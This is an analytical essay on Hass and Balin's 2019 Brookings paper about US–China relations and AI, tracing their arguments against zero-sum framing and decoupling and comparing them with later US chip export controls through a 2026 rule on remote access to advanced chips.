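# Hass and Balin's 2019 Brookings paper on US–China relations in the age of AI

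## The paper and its picture of two countries ahead of the rest

In early January 2019 Ryan Hass and Zach Balin, members of the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published a short policy paper called *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. They argued that the United States should compete with China over artificial intelligence (AI) but stop treating every Chinese advance as an American loss. American policy later moved largely the other way, above all in October 2022, when the US government restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

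Hass worked in the political section of the US embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012. A CV published by Brookings (2020) lists him as director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia from 2013 to 2017 on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. He advised President Barack Obama in that post. By 2019 he was a David M. Rubenstein Fellow at Brookings, where Balin was a senior research assistant and project manager. Zhao (2019), in *Cooperation on AI urged by US expert*, a China Daily report on a talk Hass gave that March, dates the paper to early January. It appeared in Brookings' *A Blueprint for the Future of AI*, a series in which scholars from across the institution examined what AI would mean for their own fields. Hass and Balin wrote about diplomacy and said very little about how AI systems are built.

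Hass and Balin mainly criticized zero-sum framing, which treats every gain by one country as an equal loss for the other. They saw it in the almost daily comparisons with the Cold War and in talk of an AI "arms race", and they thought it did "more to conceal than clarify". They argued that a government that thinks this way has little reason to coordinate on shared problems or learn from the other country's experience.

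Hass and Balin also opposed decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment, research and supply links between two economies. American and Chinese researchers were increasingly writing papers together, and venture capital firms from both countries were investing in the same AI companies. Hass and Balin drew on a Foreign Affairs article by Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, who expected that isolating the American technology sector would help Chinese competitors gain ground, slow research and raise prices for American consumers. They accepted the narrower measure of export controls, government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or services abroad or require a licence for it, as long as Washington chose the protected technologies carefully.

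### How AI became a contest

Hass and Balin began their account with a March 2016 match in which a Google system beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, in front of more than 280 million viewers, most of them Chinese. They drew on the technologist Kai-Fu Lee's view that the match had set off an "artificial intelligence fever" in China.

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated the plan into English in *Full Translation*. The State Council set goals for three dates, including a target size for the AI industry at each.

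| By | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

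Hass and Balin summarised the goal for 2030 as becoming "a global leader in AI". The Chinese text sets the more ambitious goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center", a position only one country can hold. This wording helps explain why many in Washington read the plan as a bid to displace the United States.

Chinese officials added to the alarm by speaking of military-civil fusion, the policy of developing technology jointly for civilian and military use. Some Americans also feared that China would set global technical standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Dean Garfield, who headed an American technology industry association, described the mood in Washington as "hysteria".

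The US government responded largely by trying to slow China down. Hass and Balin listed tighter screening of foreign investment in core technologies, closer scrutiny of academic exchanges, tariffs on selected sectors, more prosecutions for economic espionage and more money for counter-intelligence. For example, the Trump administration had blocked the sale of the chip company Lattice Semiconductor to a group that included a Chinese venture capital firm. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which provided for new controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". The Commerce Department's list of candidates included computer vision, speech recognition and natural language understanding, so AI could already face export controls when Hass and Balin wrote.

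### The ZTE case

The case of ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, bears directly on Hass and Balin's argument, but they did not discuss it. ZTE had sold equipment containing American technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions, and it settled with the US government in March 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018), the company then falsely told officials that it had disciplined or would discipline the employees responsible, but paid those employees bonuses instead. On 15 April 2018 the department activated a suspended order that cut ZTE off from American exports.

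ZTE could no longer buy American-designed chips, and it had no substitute because international telecommunications standards specify many of these products. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a later study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how the company fell within months from rapid growth to the edge of bankruptcy. President Donald Trump then stepped in at the personal request of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The new settlement was still harsh. The U.S. Department of Commerce put the penalty at $1.761 billion, made ZTE replace its entire board and senior leadership, and kept a further ban in reserve for ten years.

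Chinese officials responded quickly. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended heavily on American, Japanese and European suppliers. Seven of them related directly to semiconductors. In November Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that China had to avoid "repeating this disaster", and Xi said that foreign protectionism was forcing the country towards self-reliance. Many Chinese observers thought ZTE had been reckless, but according to DigiChina's *China’s Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI’s Core*, Washington's power to practically destroy a major Chinese company "focused many minds".

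It is hard to establish how much of the shift came from ZTE alone. CSIS treats April 2018 as the decisive moment, more so than October 2022. But it grants that China had been trying to replace imported technology since at least 2015, and that the trade war and US measures against other Chinese companies also contributed. The ban seems to have turned this effort from an economic ambition into an urgent matter of national security.

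The ZTE case supports Hass and Balin's warning about self-harm, since a cut-off like this gives Chinese firms a strong reason to stop buying American products. Axios' *ZTE sanctions might strengthen Chinese tech* (2018) had raised that possibility within weeks of the ban. But the case also makes one of their judgements look dated. They listed among China's weaknesses the chance that Beijing might "in the future" press companies to buy components at home, but Chinese leaders were already calling for self-reliance in core technologies before the paper came out.

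### The forecast

Hass and Balin expected the United States and China to pull further ahead of all other countries in economic size, pace of innovation and overall national power, driven mainly by their technology sectors. They credited both countries with world-class research expertise, deep pools of capital, abundant data, largely supportive government policy and intense competition between innovative companies. They thought no other country would soon be able to match this combination. At a Brookings event two months later, recorded in Brookings' *How China and the U.S. Are Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Hass explained that if most of the economic gains from AI go to two countries, their power grows relative to everyone else's.

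Hass and Balin concluded that neither country would be able to dominate the other or impose its will, "at least in peacetime conditions". Most of their reasons concern China, whose companies faced unsettled rules on data, pressure to serve the Communist Party, growing obstacles to buying technology abroad and the risk that state money would produce booms followed by busts. Hass added at the March event that China had spent massively to become a world leader in both railways and commercial aircraft, and had succeeded only in railways. These are sensible reasons to doubt that China would dominate, but Hass and Balin leave the reader to infer from China's strengths why the United States could not dominate China.

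Hass and Balin expected AI to sharpen the rivalry between the United States and China in military affairs, trade and politics, and Hass described it in March as "an accelerant of rivalry and tension rather than a shock absorber". Both societies would also be among the first to face disruption from AI, such as job losses from automation and widening inequality, and each could learn from how the other coped. Hass called the resulting relationship "competitive interdependence", meaning that the two countries are fundamentally competitors but would harm themselves if the competition got out of control.

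This last step supports the argument against zero-sum framing, and it does not depend much on the first. The growing lead of the United States and China over Germany or Japan does not show how much it matters to an American official which of the two is in front. An official who worries about Chinese military power will look at the gap with China, however far behind other countries are. The shared disruption is a better reason for cooperation, because one country's success in, say, retraining workers does not hurt the other.

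### What the figures support

Hass and Balin took their best-known number from the consultancy PwC. They wrote that the United States and China would capture 70 percent of the $15.7 trillion that AI was expected to add to the global economy by 2030. In *Sizing the prize*, PwC estimated that AI could contribute "up to" $15.7 trillion to world output in 2030, and it assigned almost 70 percent of this, or $10.7 trillion, to China and North America, not to China and the United States alone. The American share must therefore be smaller than the paper implies, though probably not by much, since the United States makes up most of North America's economy. Hass also spoke of "profits" at the March event, but PwC's figure refers to economic output.

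The split between the two is more important. Quartz reported that PwC expected AI to add about $7 trillion to China's economy and $3.7 trillion to North America's, increases of 26 percent and 14.5 percent. Adding the two shares together hides the fact that China would gain nearly twice as much. A reader who already thinks in zero-sum terms could use the same forecast to argue that AI will help China overtake the United States. PwC also saw opportunities for emerging markets to "leapfrog" richer countries, which fits poorly with the idea that nobody else can catch up.

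The other figure is a count of companies. Hass and Balin wrote, without a footnote, that about half of the roughly 4,500 companies involved in AI operated in the United States and one-third in China. Chinese researchers counting at about the same time found a much smaller Chinese share. China Daily reported that Tsinghua University in Beijing had counted 2,028 companies in the United States and 1,011, about a fifth of the world total, in China. Yicai Global's *China Made Up 75% of World's AI Funding In 2018* (2019), published in the same month as the paper, gave China 1,122 companies out of 5,159, or 22 percent. The researchers presumably defined "AI company" differently. But the difference affects the forecast, because Hass and Balin's shares leave only about one-sixth of the companies for all other countries, while the Tsinghua figures leave well over a third.

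The two countries have not moved further ahead on this measure since. Tong (2026), in *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says*, reports 37,664 AI companies worldwide as of September 2025, with 13,725 in the United States, 6,003 in China and nearly half elsewhere. But this count gives a start-up with ten employees the same weight as Google. Only five of the 50 leading AI companies were outside the United States and China, according to The Wire China's *A.I. Revs Up* (2021). That is better evidence that the two countries are ahead of the rest than the number Hass and Balin chose.

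### Chips and compute

Hass and Balin did not include chips or compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models) among the strengths they credited to both countries. They came closest to mentioning either when they warned against "collapsing ICT supply chains" (information and communications technology) and when they referred to the components that Chinese firms buy.

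The omission was common at the time. Two years later, The Wire China still described data as "widely seen as the key" to progress in AI. But others had paid attention to hardware. China's State Council listed "high-end chips" in its 2017 plan as one of the areas where the country lagged. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 GovAI report on Chinese AI strategy, Oxford researcher Jeffrey Ding counted hardware among the drivers of AI development, along with data and talented scientists, and described China's approach to hardware as one of catching up. In the month Hass and Balin published, Yicai Global reported a shortage of Chinese companies doing research and development on AI chips.

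The gap affects the second step of the forecast. Both countries had plenty of researchers, capital and data, so they look nearly equal on a list of these resources, but they were far from equal in chips. China depended on foreign suppliers, and the ZTE ban had shown that the United States could halt a large Chinese company in peacetime by cutting off its supply. In January 2019 nobody yet knew whether Washington could do the same to a whole industry, but the claim that neither country could impose its will on the other depended on the answer.

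Chips also complicate the first step, because making them depends on other countries. CSIS judges that no single country can perform every task in producing the semiconductors that a modern economy needs. The Netherlands and Japan had few leading AI companies, but their firms made equipment that chip manufacturers in China could not easily replace.

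## The risks they saw and the steps they proposed

Hass and Balin divided the effects of AI on the US–China relationship into four areas: military affairs, trade, politics and society. In each area, they asked where the two countries could gain by working together and where they would have to manage a conflict of interest. They expected cooperation on shared problems to give both governments more confidence when they turned to the conflicts.

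Hass and Balin assumed that the rivalry would grow, and they wrote that the United States should keep defending itself "vigorously". But an accidental war would be a disaster for both countries, whichever had the better AI, and neither government can rule one out by itself. If officials in Washington treat every contact with Beijing as a concession, they give up a chance to make the United States safer.

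### Military and security

Hass and Balin thought the risk of miscalculation was greatest between the two countries' militaries. The countries were already in a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. As weapons became more autonomous, each government would be tempted to bring AI research under state control and reveal less about it. Each would then have to guess the other's capabilities, and would probably assume the worst.

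Hass and Balin gave the example of a clash in the South China Sea. The United States and China were both investing heavily in systems that make decisions with very little human involvement. If such systems faced each other, they could react faster than commanders could follow, and a small incident could grow before anyone stepped in. Hass and Balin thought this was most likely if the technology advanced faster than the procedures for keeping people in control of decisions. They compared the coming change in warfare to the arrival of cavalry, the rifled musket and the combination of tanks with air support.

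Pascal and Hwang (2019), who shared Hass and Balin's general outlook, expected much less from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, they predicted that for the foreseeable future it would only gradually improve existing weapons, drones and battlefield awareness. The worry about escalation would hold even if they were right, because even modest automation can speed up a clash.

Hass and Balin wanted the two governments to start setting limits on AI in war. They suggested drawing on how states had developed the norms behind earlier arms control treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but did not say which lessons would carry over. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant and count declared stockpiles, but a navy can change how autonomous a ship's systems are by updating the software. The convention is therefore more useful as a model for agreeing on what is unacceptable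 than for verifying compliance.

At the March 2019 event, Hass said the Chinese expected the United States to stay committed to aircraft carriers and other older systems, and saw AI as a chance to leapfrog it. This is another obstacle, though Hass did not present it as one, because a government that hopes to overtake its rival with a new technology has less reason to accept limits on that technology.

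### Trade

In trade, Hass and Balin feared that the world would split into one group of countries using American technology and standards and another using Chinese ones. They expected Europe, North America, South America and Australia largely to adopt American technology, and Asia, Africa and the Middle East to adopt Chinese technology. They saw an early sign of this split in the contest over 5G, the mobile networks that countries were then starting to build, because it might end in two incompatible systems.

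Both countries would lose customers in such a split. Chinese companies would sell mainly to developing countries with little money for new technology, and American companies would compete fiercely with each other in rich ones. This is one of the better arguments in the paper because it relies only on self-interest. But the paper's division of the world is crude, because it puts all of Asia on the Chinese side, including Japan and South Korea, which are American allies with strong technology companies.

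5G was also an awkward example, because in 2018 the two countries still depended on each other in the industry that seemed closest to splitting. Hass and Balin based their case against decoupling on an article by Laskai and Sacks, reprinted in Majalla as *The Right Way to Protect America’s Innovation Advantage*. It describes American and Chinese companies quietly developing and testing 5G equipment together. Laskai and Sacks doubted that either country could introduce 5G soon without the other's help.

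Hass and Balin asked leaders in both countries to consider whether a split served their interests once a "less politically charged moment" arrived. But governments were already choosing their 5G suppliers, and replacing a network after it is built is expensive. Much of the division might therefore have become permanent before relations calmed.

### Politics and the 2015 cyber agreement

Hass and Balin's third worry was that one country would use AI to interfere in the other's politics. They started from Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election and borrowed a scenario from their Brookings colleague Elaine Kamarck. In it, software that identifies swing voters is linked to an AI system with a human voice, which calls each voter and argues against a candidate on the issues that voter cares about. Hass and Balin said there was no public evidence that China had done anything of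 the kind. But they thought that if such interference spread and people stopped trusting election results, Beijing could tell other governments that democracies were brittle and that its own system delivered faster growth.

Surveillance was the more immediate concern. China was using AI to track its citizens' movements, messages and spending, and might sell the same tools to foreign leaders who wanted tighter control. Hass and Balin wrote that this could intensify ideological competition even if Beijing did not intend it to.

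Hass and Balin cited the agreement that Obama and Xi reached in September 2015 as a precedent for setting limits. The two presidents promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly support such theft. According to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, they also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious activity and to set up a high-level dialogue. The G20 group of large economies later endorsed a similar rule. But by the time Hass and Balin wrote, reports suggested that China had resumed the hacking.

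The history of the agreement supports Hass and Balin less than they implied, because the United States got it by threatening sanctions, and mutual reassurance had little to do with it. Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014 for stealing trade secrets. In the summer of 2015, news reports said that the Obama administration was ready to impose sanctions on state-owned companies and senior officials. The sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent one of its highest-ranking officials to negotiate.

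It is also unclear how much the agreement achieved. The security company FireEye counted 60 network break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the fall seems to have begun before the agreement, and Segal and Laskai thought a reorganisation of China's military hackers might explain it as well as American pressure did. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the terms. He also said that attacks had dropped dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

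Segal and Laskai gave two possible reasons for the return of the hacking but did not settle which was right. China may never have meant to stop, and may have moved the work from easily detected military units to more skilled spies. Or Chinese leaders may have decided, after the Trump administration's tariffs and investment restrictions, that they had little left to gain by keeping their word. The second explanation fits Hass and Balin's argument because it attributes the loss of an agreement to broad confrontation. If the first is right, any AI agreement that outsiders cannot check would be hard to rely on.

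In light of the reported breach, Hass and Balin proposed that talks about interference in other countries' politics begin as a Track II dialogue. In such dialogues, non-officials, such as scholars and former officials, hold talks that prepare or inform those between governments.

### Society

Hass and Balin expected the most cooperation on the social effects of AI. They cited an OECD estimate that 10 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Former Treasury secretary Larry Summers had predicted that about a third of American men aged 25 to 54 could be out of work by mid-century, and Kai-Fu Lee thought 40 to 50 percent of American jobs could technically be automated within ten to twenty years. Hass and Balin presented these as low and high estimates of the same thing, but the three figures measure risk, unemployment and technical possibility, which can differ greatly. Their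 argument depends only on the weaker claim that both countries would have to rethink education and welfare, and perhaps consider a basic income, at about the same time.

Hass and Balin put health care first among the opportunities. The United States and China had the world's two largest health care markets and ageing populations, and both could use AI to read medical images, diagnose disease and search for treatments. They also suggested sharing data and expertise on weather, energy use, climate change and illegal fishing, and setting joint standards for products such as driverless cars.

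These projects overlapped with the rivalry. Shared medical research needs data to cross borders, and Robb Gordon, a lawyer for the chip company Intel who spoke alongside Hass in March, pointed out that China's cybersecurity law barred companies from sending certain data abroad. Standards also caused conflict, as Hass and Balin had said about 5G.

### The four recommendations

Only the first recommendation, "mutual reassurance", requires action from Beijing. Hass and Balin wanted leaders of both countries to declare jointly that they would manage the areas where AI increased competition and encourage collaboration where both could benefit. They thought senior officials talked about AI far too little. A joint statement would commit neither government to much, but it would encourage experts in both countries to discuss AI when they met.

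Hass and Balin advised Americans to "maintain perspective". They wrote that Chinese AI developers were not "ten-foot-tall giants" and that China's plan to lead the world was still mostly an ambition. They replied to those impressed by how much data China had that Google and Facebook each had more users than China had people. Hass did not belittle the Chinese effort, and told the March audience he had read that the city of Tianjin alone would spend more on AI research than the European Union. But he and Balin believed that a confident United States would find it easier to exchange lessons with China. The weakness of this reasoning is that it makes openness depend on being ahead, so if China caught up, American officials would lose one of the reasons Hass and Balin had given them for cooperating.

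Hass and Balin's advice to "invest in strengths" concerned what the US government could do at home. They wanted easier immigration for leading innovators, policies that attracted capital, and closer links between universities, government laboratories and companies. In March Hass said these links had frayed, and he added training in science and engineering to the list. Senator Marco Rubio had recently called for an American industrial policy to match China's, but Hass preferred to rely on what had worked before, and cited Google's founding by two graduate students. The United States could take these steps whatever China did, and would benefit under either view of the rivalry.

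The last recommendation, "find our friends", was openly competitive. Hass and Balin urged Washington to work with allies to align controls on exports and arms sales, and reviews of foreign investment, so that less dual-use (civilian and military) technology reached China. They also wanted allies to help develop AI for defence and press China to change its behaviour.

Hass was just as willing to compete when he described "competitive interdependence" in March. He said the United States should deter China from undermining American alliances and from creating an exclusive sphere of influence in Asia, and should continue to "outpace China" in technology. He also wanted China to carry more of the burden on climate change, nuclear proliferation and pandemics. He proposed guardrails for the competition because he did not expect it to end.

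The first and last recommendations are in tension. Chinese leaders would hear an American president promise constructive management of AI while American diplomats organised other countries to deny China the technology. Hass and Balin's own account of the security dilemma suggests how Beijing would react, but they did not discuss which message it would believe.

### How cooperation would start

Hass and Balin said that cooperation builds confidence, but they did not explain how distrustful governments would begin cooperating. Confidence also probably would not spread from one area to another. After a successful joint project on cancer screening, an American admiral would know no more about how much freedom the Chinese navy gives its drones.

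A more promising starting point in the paper is that neither government wants its machines to start a war by accident, so each has a reason to agree on limits even if it trusts the other very little. By this reasoning, the two governments could begin with the most dangerous subject without first building goodwill on easier ones. Pascal and Hwang took roughly this approach in December 2019. They supported a proposal by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that reported to the US Congress, for official talks with China and Russia on AI safety, military uses of AI and its role in commanding nuclear weapons. They compared these talks to Cold War arms control negotiations.

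Pascal and Hwang also asked what the goal of an AI race would be. Machine learning is a large collection of methods, used for everything from recognising images to composing music, and they doubted anyone could say what it would mean for a country to win at it. They still thought American leadership in AI was "imperative", and they took leadership to include shaping the rules for AI's use and spreading its benefits.

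### The small yard and the high fence

Hass and Balin supported "small yard, high fence" export controls, which strictly protect a few key technologies and leave other trade open. They credited the phrase to Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, as Laskai and Sacks had done three months earlier.

Gates did promote the idea, but in different words. When he presented the policy on 20 April 2010, he called for a system in which "higher walls are placed around fewer, more critical items", according to the transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (Gates 2010). The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*, issued the same day, states the goal as "to build high walls around a smaller yard". Fox Business' *Obama Fleshes Out Plan to Revamp Export Controls* later attributed nearly the same words to Gates,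 while Abramson, in *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*, gave the common version as "higher fences around fewer items". The familiar phrase seems to be a polished form of these.

Gates also had a different purpose. He wanted to spare allies delays in American export licensing and concentrate on keeping dangerous technology from terrorist groups and rogue states. He complained that the government reviewed tens of thousands of licence applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approved well over 95 percent of them. A British military transport plane had sat disabled in Australia for hours because American law required permission for the repair. Hass and Balin applied his idea to competition with another great power, and they asked allies to restrict more.

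They also left out the parts of Gates's plan that limited the size of the yard. Gates wanted the strictest controls for technologies that mattered to America's military advantage, especially those "that no foreign company or government can duplicate". Officials would loosen controls on an item as it became less sensitive. In *Emily Kilcrease, senior fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC*, Kilcrease says the original idea was that the United States would allow most commercial trade in dual-use goods as long as it was confident of staying one to two generations ahead of China.

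The choice of rule has practical consequences. Suppose that only American companies can make a chip with important military uses, and that it is two generations behind their best. Under Kilcrease's rule, the companies could probably sell it to commercial customers in China, but under Gates's it would be a candidate for the strictest controls. Hass and Balin asked for "policy precision" but gave no rule. This also weakens their recommendation on allies, since governments cannot align their controls until they agree on what to control.

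The line is especially hard to draw for AI. In March 2019 Justin Sherman, a fellow at the think tank New America, criticised the Trump administration's proposed export controls in a Nextgov article, *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*. He quoted R. David Edelman of MIT, who thought export rules might be unable to separate military from civilian AI. Sherman shared Hass and Balin's objection to the "arms race" framing and feared that broad controls would cut American universities and companies off from money and knowledge. He preferred to target intellectual property theft through more FBI investigations and sanctions on the Chinese organisations involved. That approach punishes particular acts, so officials don't have to decide in advance which parts of AI are dangerous.

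Other writers later took up the question that Hass and Balin had left open. Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) reports little agreement in Washington on whether a partial separation would cut 15 percent of technological ties or 85 percent. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo blames the later expansion of technology restrictions partly on officials' failure to define "advanced" technology clearly.

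CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes critics who feared that the yard of restricted technologies would keep growing as China's abilities changed, as American goals widened, or as each government retaliated against the other. Such retaliation is a security dilemma in trade. Hass and Balin had explained how a security dilemma works with weapons, but they did not consider that the fence they recommended could start one in trade.

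## The case for the largest possible lead, and the export controls built on it

Hass and Balin never said how far ahead of China the United States needed to stay. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, addressed that question on 16 September 2022 in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022). American officials had long followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which the country only had to be "a couple of generations ahead". Sullivan said this no longer suited the times, and that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

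The old rule kept China a fixed distance behind the United States but did not limit what China could eventually do. Each time American companies brought out a better chip, the rule treated an older one as safe to sell, so China got better chips too. That is tolerable if military strength depends only on who has the better equipment, but an older chip may be powerful enough to help any country design better missiles, even if its rivals have newer chips. Sullivan did not make this argument explicitly, but he called computing technologies "force multipliers" that drive science, economic growth and military modernisation, and he described a competitor willing to spend almost without limit to overtake the United States.

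Much of the speech matched what Hass and Balin had asked for, including funding for American research, efforts to attract foreign scientists and closer work with allies. A month later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy*, Sullivan (2022) also promised to work with China on common problems wherever possible. He avoided zero-sum framing for most of the relationship, but the largest possible lead is a zero-sum goal, since any Chinese progress in advanced chips makes the lead smaller.

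### The case against relying on cooperation

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, went further in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which covers four areas in which AI could have world-altering effects. CNAS rates the potential for US–Chinese cooperation as low on the norms of war and genetic engineering, negligible on the power of states over their citizens, and medium-low on catastrophic risks such as losing control of AI systems.

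CNAS accepts that these dangers call for cooperation but doubts that China will cooperate. It expects a "race to the bottom" if two countries are nearly equal and one refuses limits, presumably because neither would dare to hold back. It therefore wants the United States to extend its advantage in compute, data, talent and institutions as far as it can. CNAS responds to the fear that racing makes AI less safe by arguing that the race has already begun and that nobody has a better workable plan.

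Hass and Balin saw similar dangers but reached the opposite conclusion, because they took it as given that both governments would have to live with rough equality. The Cold War gives their view some support. CNAS itself says the American nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived and gave way to decades of stalemate. The two superpowers negotiated their main arms control treaties during that stalemate, so near-equality does not rule out agreed limits. CNAS could reply that the Soviet Union came to want limits and that China has shown less interest in them. CNAS still recommends more diplomatic work on norms for military AI and for AI in nuclear command.

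### Why chips

To slow a rival, a government needs something it can withhold. Published research crosses borders easily, and China has plenty of its own data, but advanced chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. They contain billions of transistors, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains, and making them takes some of the world's most sophisticated equipment. They also need high-bandwidth memory, a scarce, specialised component that feeds data to the processor quickly.

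Developers need these chips both to train a model and to run it for users. A country short of chips therefore has trouble building the best models and deploying them widely.

Triolo points out that most chip manufacturing takes place in Asia, with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan making logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations. American power over the supply chain lies in the design of the leading AI chips and in the machines that chip factories use. Washington also applies a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to send a chip to China. These controls work much better with the help of allies, which Hass and Balin had also wanted for their narrower controls.

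### October 2022 to December 2024

On 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's September speech, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most American export controls, announced new restrictions in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Companies now needed a licence to send China certain advanced computing chips, computers containing them, or parts for supercomputers, and to supply Chinese factories that made advanced chips. Logic chips counted as advanced if they were of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, and two kinds of memory chip had separate limits. Americans needed a licence even to help such factories with their work. Officials would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories and would decide case by case for those owned by multinational companies.

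The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military reasons for the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes China using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. The bureau also argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which goods would end up in weapons. The chip controls applied to buyers throughout China rather than trying to separate military from civilian AI, which some had worried export rules could not do.

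Six days later, at a public briefing on 13 October, officials gave a broader reason for the new controls, linking them to Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Officials have some basis for deciding which exports are harmless when the reason is military, but very little when the goal is maximum lead. Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, as saying that export controls were never designed to preserve American technological dominance.

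Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon produced versions for China that stayed within the limits, including the A800. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new test in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The bureau stopped considering how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", meaning performance relative to the chip's size. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China now needed a licence wherever they took delivery. The bureau also extended the chip controls to every country under an American arms embargo and covered more manufacturing equipment, but exempted chips for consumer products.

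On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the next large package of controls in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The controls covered high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software. The bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that need a licence to receive American goods. It said it aimed to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair China's attempt to build its own chip industry.

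### The reversals of 2025 and the rule on rented chips

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

The administration's policy on chips designed for China changed direction more than once. Nvidia had by then made another chip, the H20, to comply with the October 2023 limits. It turned out to be well suited to inference, or running trained models, which was becoming a larger part of AI work. Triolo reports that in April 2025 the administration told Nvidia and two other chip companies that they needed licences for such chips and should expect refusal. That summer, it agreed to let H20 sales resume.

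In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. ABC News reports that the bureau issued a rule in January 2026 allowing case-by-case review of licences for the H200 and similar chips, subject to security and supply conditions. Those conditions were so demanding that officials had approved no exports by late February. Still, offering China the H200 while holding back Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

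Chinese companies had meanwhile found that they could use the chips without owning them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology firms. The hardware never entered China, so the existing controls did not stop the trade.

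The government issued a rule against this in November 2026. Accounts date it differently because it came out in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. According to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the bureau filed the text for public inspection on the 16th, and the rule took effect on publication on the 19th.

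The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies significant computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing capacity. That is roughly 760 H200 chips, based on Nvidia's published specifications. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. The bureau exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

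The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Suppliers could still send chips to American-owned companies there without a licence if they reported the shipments. The bureau made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories in other countries, and it formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

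Unusually, the press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department must have resisted the rule to the end. Four years after Sullivan's speech, American officials still disagreed about how much to withhold from China.

### How large the yard became

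Sullivan made "small yard, high fence" official language in his speech of 12 October 2022. He said that think tanks and universities had used the phrase for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." He wanted the chokepoints for foundational technologies inside the yard. The bureau still used the phrase when it announced the December 2024 controls.

A "small yard" fits poorly with the goal of the largest possible lead. It requires officials to limit what they control, but an official who wants the largest lead always has a reason to add the next machine or component that would help China catch up. Even if Sullivan meant a very large lead in very few technologies, protecting just one of them means extending controls to a long supply chain, because a factory needs many kinds of machine, as well as special software and materials, to make one advanced chip.

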